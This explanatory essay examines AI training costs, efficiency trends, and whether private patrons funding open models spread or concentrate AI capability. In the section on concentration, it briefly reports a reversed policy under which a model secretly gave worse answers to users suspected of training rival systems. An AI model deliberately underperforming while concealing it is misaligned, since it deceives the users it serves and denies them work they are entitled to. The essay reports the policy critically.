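# Cheap AI Training and Private Patrons: Who Can Produce and Release Capable Models

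## What it takes to train a model, and what a patron can pay for

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a given level of ability costs less every year, even as the cost of the most advanced models rises. Most public attention goes to those advanced models, and a handful of companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on each one. But one rich person can now pay for a cheaper model of some ability and decide who gets it. Such a person is a patron, meaning someone who pays for research or for a model mainly out of private wealth, whether by gift, through a foundation or through a company they control, and who chooses what the money is spent on.

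People disagree about how patrons affect the spread of capable AI. Much of the disagreement is about what a model costs and how much of that a patron has to pay. Both depend on how developers make the model.

### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Training sets its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned.

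Developers start with data. They collect web pages, books and computer code, remove duplicates and junk, and cut the rest into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Money spent on data mostly pays for labour, though developers get much of that labour free. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), a position paper, values the human work behind the training text far above the chips, energy and engineers. Like the large companies, a patron can avoid paying for this work, because anyone can download big, cleaned collections of public text. Choosing and mixing these collections well is harder. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, ranks data curation above everything except how often a team gets to train.

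Nobody can work out in advance which data and settings will do best, so teams run many small trial trainings and change one thing in each. Intuition is a poor guide to these choices. Training on scientific papers, a seemingly ideal source, can make a small model worse because their narrow academic style differs so much from general text. Full-size runs also go wrong, and the Hugging Face team restarted one after a trillion tokens. The development cost, which covers everything spent to get to the released model, can therefore be several times the cost of the final training run that produces it. For Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that 82% of the chip time went on work outside the final runs.

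Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage. The model predicts each next token in the text and adjusts its weights slightly after each prediction. This takes computing work, or compute, on specialised chips called GPUs. Buyers usually pay for it by the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Developers of the largest models run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Hugging Face's engineers think only two or three people could pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3 today, given enough chips.

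A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. To correct this, developers post-train the model. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, often of good answers to requests. They may then use reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. At this stage money pays for a lot of human labour and, for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, a good deal of compute as well. Morrison and colleagues measured about 7,100 GPU-hours of separate post-training for the larger Olmo 3 model that follows instructions, and about 96,600 for the reasoning version. Pretraining the base model that both versions share took about 1.05 million.

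Releasing a model can cost almost nothing or a great deal. A developer can publish the weights so that anyone may download, run and alter the model (an open-weight release), in which case users supply the computers. Or the developer can keep the weights and let people send requests to its own machines, which it must pay to run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent roughly $2.7 billion on serving its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. A patron who doesn't want customers can avoid this expense.

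### Two formulas, and a model that cost €500,000

The price of a training run is simple multiplication:

dollars = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The amount of computing in the run, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), is:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, usually well under half, because chips wait for data and for each other.

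EngGPT2 illustrates both. Engineering Group, an Italian information technology company, trained the model on 2.5 trillion tokens, about a quarter of them Italian, and published the weights. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) report the chip time and utilisation for each phase. Two phases came between pretraining and post-training, one to accustom the model to long documents and one, called "mid-training", on a smaller set of high-quality data. The team used NVIDIA A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, and assumed a price of €2 per GPU-hour.

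| Phase | GPU-hours | Cost at €2 | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | €470,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Long documents | 2,000 | €4,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | €24,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | €8,000 | under 10% | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Total | about 250,000 | about €500,000 | | 5.7 × 10^22 |

For pretraining, the team ran 256 chips for about 8 days and 512 chips for about 15 more. That is 49,000 plus 184,000 GPU-hours, close to the 235,000 in the table's pretraining row. At 21% utilisation, each chip performed 65.5 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds an hour and 235,000 GPU-hours gives 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

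Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, join the two formulas into one, which lets them price a run when a developer has disclosed only its FLOP:

dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Cost estimates assume pretraining utilisation of anywhere from 15% to 35%, so they can differ by more than a factor of two even at the same prices. Good engineers save money by raising utilisation. EngGPT2's pretraining reached 31% in its best stretches. If the team had held that level throughout, the same work would have taken about 159,000 GPU-hours and cost about €150,000 less.

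The price per GPU-hour varies even more. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the A100 at about $1.35 an hour in October 2026, which would put EngGPT2's 250,000 hours at roughly $340,000. For the newer H100, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an index of actual transactions at $2.74 that month and a median advertised rate of $3.53. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on automated mathematics, calculates its costs at the $6.88 Amazon's cloud service was asking for the same chip in late September. A patron who doesn't compare prices can therefore pay about two and a half times the transaction price.

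The €500,000 is best read as the price of the final training run alone. The four phases account for all the GPU-hours in it, so it includes no trial runs. It also includes no salaries, although the paper has twenty named authors. The data came from public collections that other people had already cleaned. A patron starting with no team would pay considerably more for the same model. Ciarfaglia and colleagues place EngGPT2 level with older open models of around 8 to 16 billion parameters, far below a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time). The FLOP figure matters because some laws set duties by compute rather than cost. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, about 175 times EngGPT2's total.

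### What a small purse buys, and a large one

A model can be trained for much less than €500,000. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes one pretrained for under $6,900 of compute that performs almost as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models trained on very small budgets do have weaknesses, though. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model pretrained on 50 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the amount used for EngGPT2. Agaram translates between Tamil and English better than Sarvam-1, a rival trained on about 4 trillion tokens, but it scores at or near chance on tests of knowledge. On one reading comprehension test it got 28%, while Sarvam-1 got 58%. The team suspects that training volume explains the gap but did not test this.

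A patron can also start from a published model and pay only for further training. *AI's Never Just One Thing* (Jernite and Luccioni, 2026) traces one example. The compute for Alibaba's general-purpose base model cost an estimated $410,000, and further training on mathematics added about $25,000. The Chinese social media company Weibo then spent $7,800, under 2% of the total, to turn the result into VibeThinker, a small model that does well on coding problems. The saving depends on someone else having published the earlier models, and the resulting model is good at only a narrow range of tasks.

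At the other end, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the cost of training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars, with chips making up half to two-thirds of development cost and research staff a quarter to a half. Few people are rich enough to fund that for long. The interesting cases are between these extremes, at sums that thousands of individuals could afford.

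### Three things that "distribution" can mean

Claims that AI capabilities are becoming more or less widely distributed may be about who can train a model, who can release one, or who can use one. Training requires money, chips, data and people with the skills to use them. Releasing a model requires having a trained one and being free to publish it, which often means getting the consent of a gatekeeper such as an employer, a funder or a regulator. Using a model requires only a subscription, or access to the model and a machine that can run it.

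A patron can widen access to a capable model without increasing the number of organisations that can train one, or the reverse. Suppose five laboratories in the world can train a model of some given ability, and all five keep the weights private and sell access. If a patron who owns one of them publishes its weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, adapt it and pass copies on, and no laboratory can cut them off. The same five laboratories are still the only ones that can train such a model. If a second patron then builds a sixth laboratory and keeps its model for private use, one more organisation can train, but nobody outside it benefits.

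The example is slightly oversimplified. A published model makes imitation cheaper, because others can train their own models on its outputs, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. But this method, called distillation, needs an existing stronger model to copy, so it does not enable imitators to produce the next one. Hardware also limits who can use a published model. Small models run on a phone or an ordinary computer, but the largest open ones need data-centre chips, so in practice only companies, universities and people willing to rent the chips can use the published weights.

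### Who counts as a patron

Patrons mainly spend their own wealth and mainly decide for themselves which models to fund. An investor also risks private money, but buys a share in an enterprise and normally leaves the choice of models to its managers. A company spends money from customers, lenders and shareholders, and its directors answer to the owners. Engineering Group is a company, so EngGPT2 is not a patron's model, but its cost is a good example of what a patron could pay. A state spends public money through budgets and under laws that bind its officials. Patrons do not have to persuade any of these people, and they may still hope for a profit.

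A founder who both funds and runs a laboratory is a patron for as long as most of the money is their own, and stops being one when customers and outside investors pay most of the costs, even if the founder keeps control. The change is one of degree, and it can happen within a few years. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes an arrangement in which a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits, while a separate trust elects most of the board. This gives the co-founders a great deal of control, but other people's money pays for the models.

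There are three competing views of how private patrons affect AI. The first is that they make it less concentrated, because falling costs let people outside the big companies train good models and give them away. The second is that the largest spenders keep their lead, because cheaper training helps them too and, as Epoch AI argues, copying has not spared smaller laboratories the cost of experiments. The third is that one patron's release can endanger everyone. People who hold these views disagree about whether reaching a given level of ability matters more than how far a model is behind the frontier, how much followers can copy, and whether a model a patron could afford might do serious harm before anyone could stop its release.

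## Why the same capability gets cheaper while the best models get dearer

Training a model of a given capability is getting cheaper while training the best models is getting more expensive, partly for the same reason. Better chips and training methods let a newcomer match last year's models for less money, and they also let the leading companies get further with the money they have. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a small formal model of this, which gives the numbers that the argument about patrons depends on.

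### From dollars to performance

The model chains two conversions. A developer invests i dollars in training. A function f_h turns the dollars into a compute budget b, and a function f_a turns the compute into performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

f_h stands for the price-performance of hardware, meaning how many operations a dollar buys. f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how good a model those operations produce, provided the developer has enough data. Performance here is something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Pilz and colleagues keep it apart from capability, which is what the model can do in the world. Performance climbs smoothly, but a capability such as writing working code may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some level.

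Both functions improve over time. The cost of training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

A slightly simplified version shows where the two effects come from. Let a dollar buy h operations, and treat a better algorithm as a multiplier, a, on every operation. Performance then depends only on "effective compute", which is a × h × i. If some level of performance needs an effective compute of E, the price of reaching it is:

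i = E ÷ (a × h)

If a triples in one year and h grows by a factor of 1.41, the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 4.23, so more people can afford it. This is the access effect. A developer who spends the same amount as a year ago also gets 4.23 times the effective compute and can train a better model, which is the performance effect. The factor is the same because both effects come from the shift of a single curve, which can be measured along either the cost axis or the performance axis.

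Pilz and colleagues follow three actors through this process: a large compute investor that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor (perhaps a company that wants AI in its products) that spends a good deal but doesn't try to lead, and an individual or small group with little to spend. In an invented example, their budgets stay constant at $100 million, $20 million and $4 million. "Capability X" would cost $400 million today, so nobody has it. Efficiency improves fivefold at each step.

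After one step, X costs $80 million and only the large investor can afford it. After two steps, it costs $16 million and the secondary actor can afford it too. After three, it costs $3.2 million and the individual can as well. By then, the large investor's $100 million buys about 31 times the effective compute that X requires, and the investor has probably found capabilities the other two lack.

Throughout, the large investor commands 25 times the individual's effective compute, and faster progress does nothing to that ratio. What faster progress changes is the delay between the large investor's arrival at X and the individual's:

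delay in years = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

So the same speed-up can leave a patron outspent by just as much as before and still shorten the time the world has between a capability's first appearance and its spread.

### Ceilings, rising budgets and secrets

To reach this result, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, everyone gets each efficiency gain at once, and nobody can use a model they did not train themselves. They then relax these assumptions. The result also depends on the assumption that better performance is always worth having.

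That last assumption fails where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further efficiency while everyone else keeps getting cheaper access. The ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice control that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands and doesn't improve when the underlying model gets better at rare words. In these cases the performance effect fades, the access effect continues, and small spenders catch up. But in trading or litigation a tiny advantage over an opponent can decide who gets most of the winnings, and a company that has built its model into products people already use may keep its customers after others match its quality.

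But rising budgets widen the gap between the leader and the patron. If the leader multiplies its spending each year and the patron's spending stays flat, the ratio between the two grows by the same multiple. Pilz and colleagues note that investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies.

Because developers keep methods secret, each has its own f_a. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread through leaks, staff who change employers and rediscovery, but more slowly. The largest companies also have a private f_h. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e chip delivers nearly six times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's H100, based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners for its chips. A patron who rents one also pays whatever margin Google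 adds. It is hard to measure how long secrecy preserves a lead, but as a rough indication, in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. However, the best open-weight models come from companies that spend far more than most patrons could.

Distillation, which trains one model to copy another (the teacher), produces an access effect without a matching performance effect, because copying does not take a developer past the teacher. In a February 2026 essay on software progress, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for 3% of the compute. The access effect lasts as long as somebody else pays for the teacher.

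### Chips, and the price of renting them

Estimates of hardware progress per dollar agree fairly well. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of performance per dollar roughly every two years, or 1.41× a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of these chips on 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that suits AI, doubled every 1.43 years while their release prices doubled every 5.03 years. That also works out to a 1.41× yearly gain in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives 1.49× a year since 2023.

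Epoch AI gets that figure by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, after inflation. The 90% interval runs from 1.36× to 1.66×. Performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

These are all purchase prices, but a patron who wants to train one model will more likely rent, and rents went up in 2026. In the spring, *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices and a rush to secure capacity. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 and H200 prices both rose in the week to November 28. Among Blackwell chips, the B200 rose to $9.52 an hour and the B300 fell to $10.85. The two reports use different measures, so they can't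 be combined into an annual rate, but both show H100 rents rising.

Rising rents can cancel all the savings a renter would get from hardware improvements. If the rent on a chip rises 40% over a year in which algorithms become three times as efficient, the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of only about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4). Newer chips do more work per hour, which offsets part of the higher rent.

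### How fast can a follower catch up?

Algorithmic progress is the larger factor, but its rate is poorly known. The most quoted estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and co-authors, is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 3× a year across models released between 2012 and 2023. After an update to the data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes the 3× estimate. Using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, Scher tracked the least compute anyone had needed to reach each score on a composite benchmark. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gave about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold fall the following year,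 with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Ho has also revised his estimate. His best guess is now 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he warns that the number might vary from day to day.

Some of this dispute is about what to count. The 3× figure covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023. Scher's figure covers everything that helps a follower reach a score somebody has already achieved, including post-training and learning from a stronger model's outputs. Scher's is the relevant figure for a patron who wants to reproduce an existing capability. The rate at which new methods advance the frontier is probably lower.

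The catch-up figures may also be too high. Developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, so a cheap new model may match an old one's score without being as useful in general. When a small model is trained on a large model's outputs, counting only the small model's compute leaves out the large model's. And a method that picks the model with the least compute at each capability level tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Ho describes trend lines through a handful of points that imply progress of 30,000× a year, which can't be right.

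Statistical models that use all the data at once avoid that problem but need strong assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every developer has equally good software at any given date, and Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate as much as nine times the true rate.

One comparison is perhaps more persuasive than any of these fits. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. From this, Ho calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year. A several-fold yearly gain therefore seems a safe estimate, but any particular number does not. For a patron without a stronger model to learn from, 3× looks like a reasonable cautious assumption, while 10× or more is believable for a patron who has one.

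Small spenders may also gain less from each innovation than large ones. The simple version above treats an algorithmic gain as the same multiplier at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* with experiments on the key innovations of 2012 to 2023, a period for which earlier work estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain. At small scales they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding innovations from the wider literature. Over eleven years, 22,000-fold is about 2.5× a year and 100-fold is about 1.5×.

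Much of the difference seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

This is bad news for small budgets in principle, but a patron's budget is large next to these experiments. The largest used about 10^18 FLOP, and EngGPT2's €500,000 run used over 50,000 times that. If the pattern holds so far outside the range of the experiments, a patron spending that much should already get most of the gain. The finding still suggests that a company training at a thousand times the patron's scale gets more.

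### How fast the frontier gets dearer

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of frontier training is growing 3.5× a year, and frontier training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×). If the price of each operation falls by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, 5× growth in compute should raise the cost by roughly 3.3× to 3.6× a year, which is consistent with the dashboard's figure.

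Other estimates are lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that these costs have grown 2.4× a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0× to 3.1×), and projects that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. It spreads the price of chips over their working life instead of charging it all to one model. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) implies growth of 2.8× a year. The lowest estimate is about 2× a year, from a chart of Epoch AI's data to July 2026 in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. It shows the cost of the most expensive known run rising roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. The chart covers only models with a published cost estimate, so it may miss the most expensive ones.

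Spending by the leading companies has not slowed yet. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which covers both training and running models, rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that this spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI.

Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which is possible only while others hold a large share of it. Once the two companies hold most of it, their growth has to follow chip production. New capacity is growing about 2.5× a year, and capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so faster growth would be very hard to pay for.

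### Running a model has its own price

News about AI getting cheaper usually refers to the price of inference, which means using a trained model. This price determines who can use a capability, but it is weak evidence of who can train a model that has it.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running models through a whole benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by 5 to 10 times a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep prices near cost, and divided out hardware improvements. A decline of about 3× a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.

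That 3× happens to match the best-known figure for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for training halves every eight months, and a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The match is only partly reassuring, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of answering questions, while Epoch AI measured the compute used in training.

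The best models are getting more expensive to run as well as to train. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running them rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because leading models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning before answering. The price of a fixed capability still falls steeply. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27% right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, which cost roughly a third as much despite its higher price per token.

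A patron who publishes a model's weights passes these costs on to its users. A chip shortage could raise them for a while. Epoch AI suggested in May 2026 that a shortage would raise the price of frontier access and push ordinary users towards smaller models.

### When does a $300 million model cost $5 million?

With rates for both halves of the formula, one can estimate how long a patron has to wait. The following is an illustration in round numbers, not a forecast. Take a final training run that costs $300 million today and ask when the same performance will cost $5 million. The price has to fall 60-fold. If algorithms improve 3× a year and chips 1.41×, it falls 4.23-fold each year:

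years = log 60 ÷ log 4.23 ≈ 2.8

Over the same 2.8 years, the cost of a frontier run, growing 3.5× a year, rises from $300 million to about $10.5 billion. The leader outspends the patron 60 to 1 at the start and about 2,100 to 1 at the end, even though the patron then has a model as capable as the world's best at the start.

Other rates give quite different results:

| Algorithms, per year | Chips, per year | Years until the run costs $5 million | Frontier run by then, at 3.5× a year | Frontier run by then, at 2.4× a year |
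|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.41× | 3.9 | $42 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 3× | no change | 3.7 | $32 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 3× | 1.41× | 2.8 | $10.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 10× | 1.41× | 1.5 | $2.1 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 20× | 1.41× | 1.2 | $1.4 billion | $0.9 billion |

Estimates of algorithmic progress that differ tenfold only change the waiting time from about four years to a little over one. The cost of the frontier run depends far more on the assumptions, and I would not rely on the top rows of the 3.5× column, because $42 billion for a single run is more than Anthropic's entire compute spending at its late-2026 pace. If the frontier slows before then, the patron will be less far behind.

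The $5 million pays only for the final run. For Olmo 3, 82% of the chip time went to other work. A patron with the same split could put about $0.9 million of a $5 million compute budget into the final run and, with costs falling 4.23× a year, would wait about four years instead of 2.8. Good published recipes would shorten the wait, because the patron could skip experiments others have already done.

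The cost of a frontier run is also growing. At 3.5× a year, next year's run would cost $1.05 billion, and at the same 4.23× annual efficiency gain, that cost would take 3.7 years to fall to $5 million. Each further year of growth at the frontier adds about ten months to the wait. A patron with a fixed budget therefore trains a better model every year but falls further behind the newest one. This holds at any rate of efficiency gain, until frontier spending stops growing or performance reaches a ceiling.

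## The view that private patrons make AI less concentrated

People who think private patrons make AI less concentrated mostly accept that a patron with a fixed budget falls further behind the frontier every year. They argue that patrons can reduce concentration without matching the largest companies, as long as they pay for open work that everyone outside those companies can build on.

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, advocates this view and is himself a patron. He is putting $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds open computer science research. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he argues that the industry is moving towards a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced systems only if a few private companies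 let them.

Konwinski's main example is from June 2026. An Anthropic policy allowed its new model to give worse answers, without telling the user, to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. He thinks many leaders of the top laboratories are thoughtful, but "good intentions are not a governance system".

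Konwinski wants a "research commons", in which governments and philanthropists pay for frontier-scale compute that scientists from many institutions share. He concedes that it would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas those laboratories overlook. "They fight in roads, we can fight in ditches," he says in an interview reported in *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026). At Anthropic's late-2026 rate of spending on compute, his $100 million would last about a day.

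In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Ben Brooks (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, defends the freedom to release open models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a model two days before it launched a stronger closed one, and Meta, long a champion of open models, hinted that it might keep its best future models to itself. Brooks sees the companies converging on a practice of releasing models that are behind the frontier and keeping their frontier models closed.

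If that becomes the rule, he argues, businesses and public agencies will have to rent a technology they can't inspect or adapt, an arrangement he calls "digital feudalism". (Konwinski calls it "feudalism with better branding".) With an open model, outsiders can look for hidden faults before they rely on it, specialists can adapt it to their field, and users can keep their data on their own machines. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only where they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He accepts that governments might require outside testing before a release.

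### The argument in premises

Neither writer sets the argument out formally, and Brooks doesn't discuss patrons. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A few companies control the most capable models and the compute needed to make them.
2. Those companies publish less of their research than they used to.
3. Patrons can pay for useful open work that neither markets nor public funders will support.
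4. Once someone publishes weights and methods, other people can use them at little extra cost.
5. It is bad for a few organisations to decide who may study, build and use advanced AI, even if they decide well.

The conclusion is that modest private funding for open work spreads control over AI much more widely than one would expect from the amounts, and that this is good. Only the last premise is a value judgement. Brooks makes another value judgement when he says that, where there is little evidence of harm, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a restriction. Someone could accept all his factual claims and still put that burden on the developer.

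The evidence for the factual premises is uneven. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, which few organisations can pay. But in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a free model that rivals the best American ones, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). So control of capable models is less concentrated than Konwinski implies, though this model came from a company rather than a patron.

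There is decent evidence that companies are publishing less. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reports that technology companies publish less as competition intensifies. Heath adds that the leading laboratories now pay over ten times what universities do, up from two or three times a decade ago, so people who would have published are leaving universities too.

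The claim that patrons fill a gap is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Semafor says Laude's grants go to research that might otherwise "die on the vine", and a much stronger claim would be hard to support.

There is good evidence that published models spread. Brooks reports that by August 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. But large companies paid for the original models, so it is unclear whether a cheap model funded by a patron would be used nearly as much.

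A patron may do more good by publishing methods than by publishing weights. Anastasia Stasenko, in an essay for OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, calls open-weight models a "revocable gift", because a company that keeps its data and training code can withdraw the model at any time. This is too strong, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded, but the company can stop publishing new versions, and outsiders who have only the weights can't easily make a successor. Data, code and training recipes would let them try, and would save them many of the experiments that make up most of the development cost. Publishing these looks like the most plausible way for a modest sum to have a large effect.

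Konwinski also draws on the history of the internet. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that any network could use, Tim Berners-Lee designed a web that anyone could build on, and whole industries followed. This history supports openness better than it supports private patrons, because the US Defense Department paid for Cerf's early work on the protocols and Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments fund. Open foundations also did not prevent later concentration. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes how the largest technology companies benefited from the open internet and then built a closed layer on top of it.

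### Who holds the patron to account?

Konwinski's complaint about Anthropic can also be made about Konwinski. A patron who decides which research to fund, or whether to publish a model, affects other people through choices that nobody asked the patron to make.

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, makes the general version of this objection in his book *Just Giving* (2018). In an article adapted from the book, he describes large-scale philanthropy as an exercise of power without the usual checks. Foundations don't depend on customers as companies do, or on voters as elected officials do, and the people they fund rarely criticise them because they want the next grant. Taxpayers also cover part of each donation. At 2017 American rates, a $1,000 gift cost a donor in the top tax bracket only $610. By this standard, an AI patron is less accountable than Anthropic or OpenAI,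 which can lose customers and investors.

The tax point does not apply to a patron who pays for a training run directly and claims no charitable deduction. But the other problems are worse outside a foundation. Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, wrote in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* that rich individuals are a greater oddity in a democracy than foundations, because they don't have to disclose what they do and face fewer limits on lobbying.

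Reich gives part of the reply himself, since he wants to reform foundations and keep them. He thinks they can justify themselves through "discovery", meaning long-term, risky experiments that companies and elected officials avoid. Foundations' lack of accountability helps here. In *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich mentions a bill the US Senate had recently passed to defund nearly all the political science research that the National Science Foundation supported. A private funder can ignore that kind of pressure. Open AI research that won't lead to a product seems a good candidate for such money. But Reich admits he doesn't know whether foundations deliver discovery. In an interview with Carver (2020), *State-Sponsored Empire Building*, he likened running one to having tenure at a university, where people who are free to take risks often don't.

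Six leaders of American philanthropy, including the heads of the Ford Foundation and the John Templeton Foundation, offer a different defence in *We Disagree on Many Things, but We Speak With One Voice* (Dill, Enright and colleagues, 2023). They argue that philanthropy contributes most when donors pursue their own aims without interference, because donors then support many ideas, including conflicting ones. If so, no single patron has to answer to the public, because another patron can fund opposing ideas.

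That defence depends on having many patrons who disagree with each other. If most AI patrons made their money in the technology industry, they may share its blind spots. Reich told Carver that a rich donor could turn against the corporate power that made her rich, but that this is unlikely to happen often.

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings doubts that discovery needs the rich. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, she proposes that governments cut the tax breaks for foundations and hand out the money through an open contest, perhaps in awards of $10 million or $50 million, with a jury or a lottery choosing the winners. Reich thought this sounded much like what the National Science Foundation already does. In AI, her proposal is a more serious rival to patronage than it would have been a few years ago, because falling training costs help a public contest as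 much as a patron. One $10 million award would pay for a final training run like EngGPT2's many times over.

The objection seems right about legitimacy, but it does little to weaken the claim about concentration. Ten unaccountable patrons who publish what they fund would still spread control over AI more widely than three unaccountable companies that don't. A patron who publishes weights also gives up the power to decide who uses them, while a company that sells access can change its terms at any time. The decision to release remains concentrated, because one person can make it for everyone and nobody can undo it.

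### Who profits from openness?

The other objection is that people who call for openness often stand to make money from it. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, argues that self-interest has largely taken over the debate. Nvidia benefits when many developers train and run models and none of them is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. Opponents have interests too, because open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

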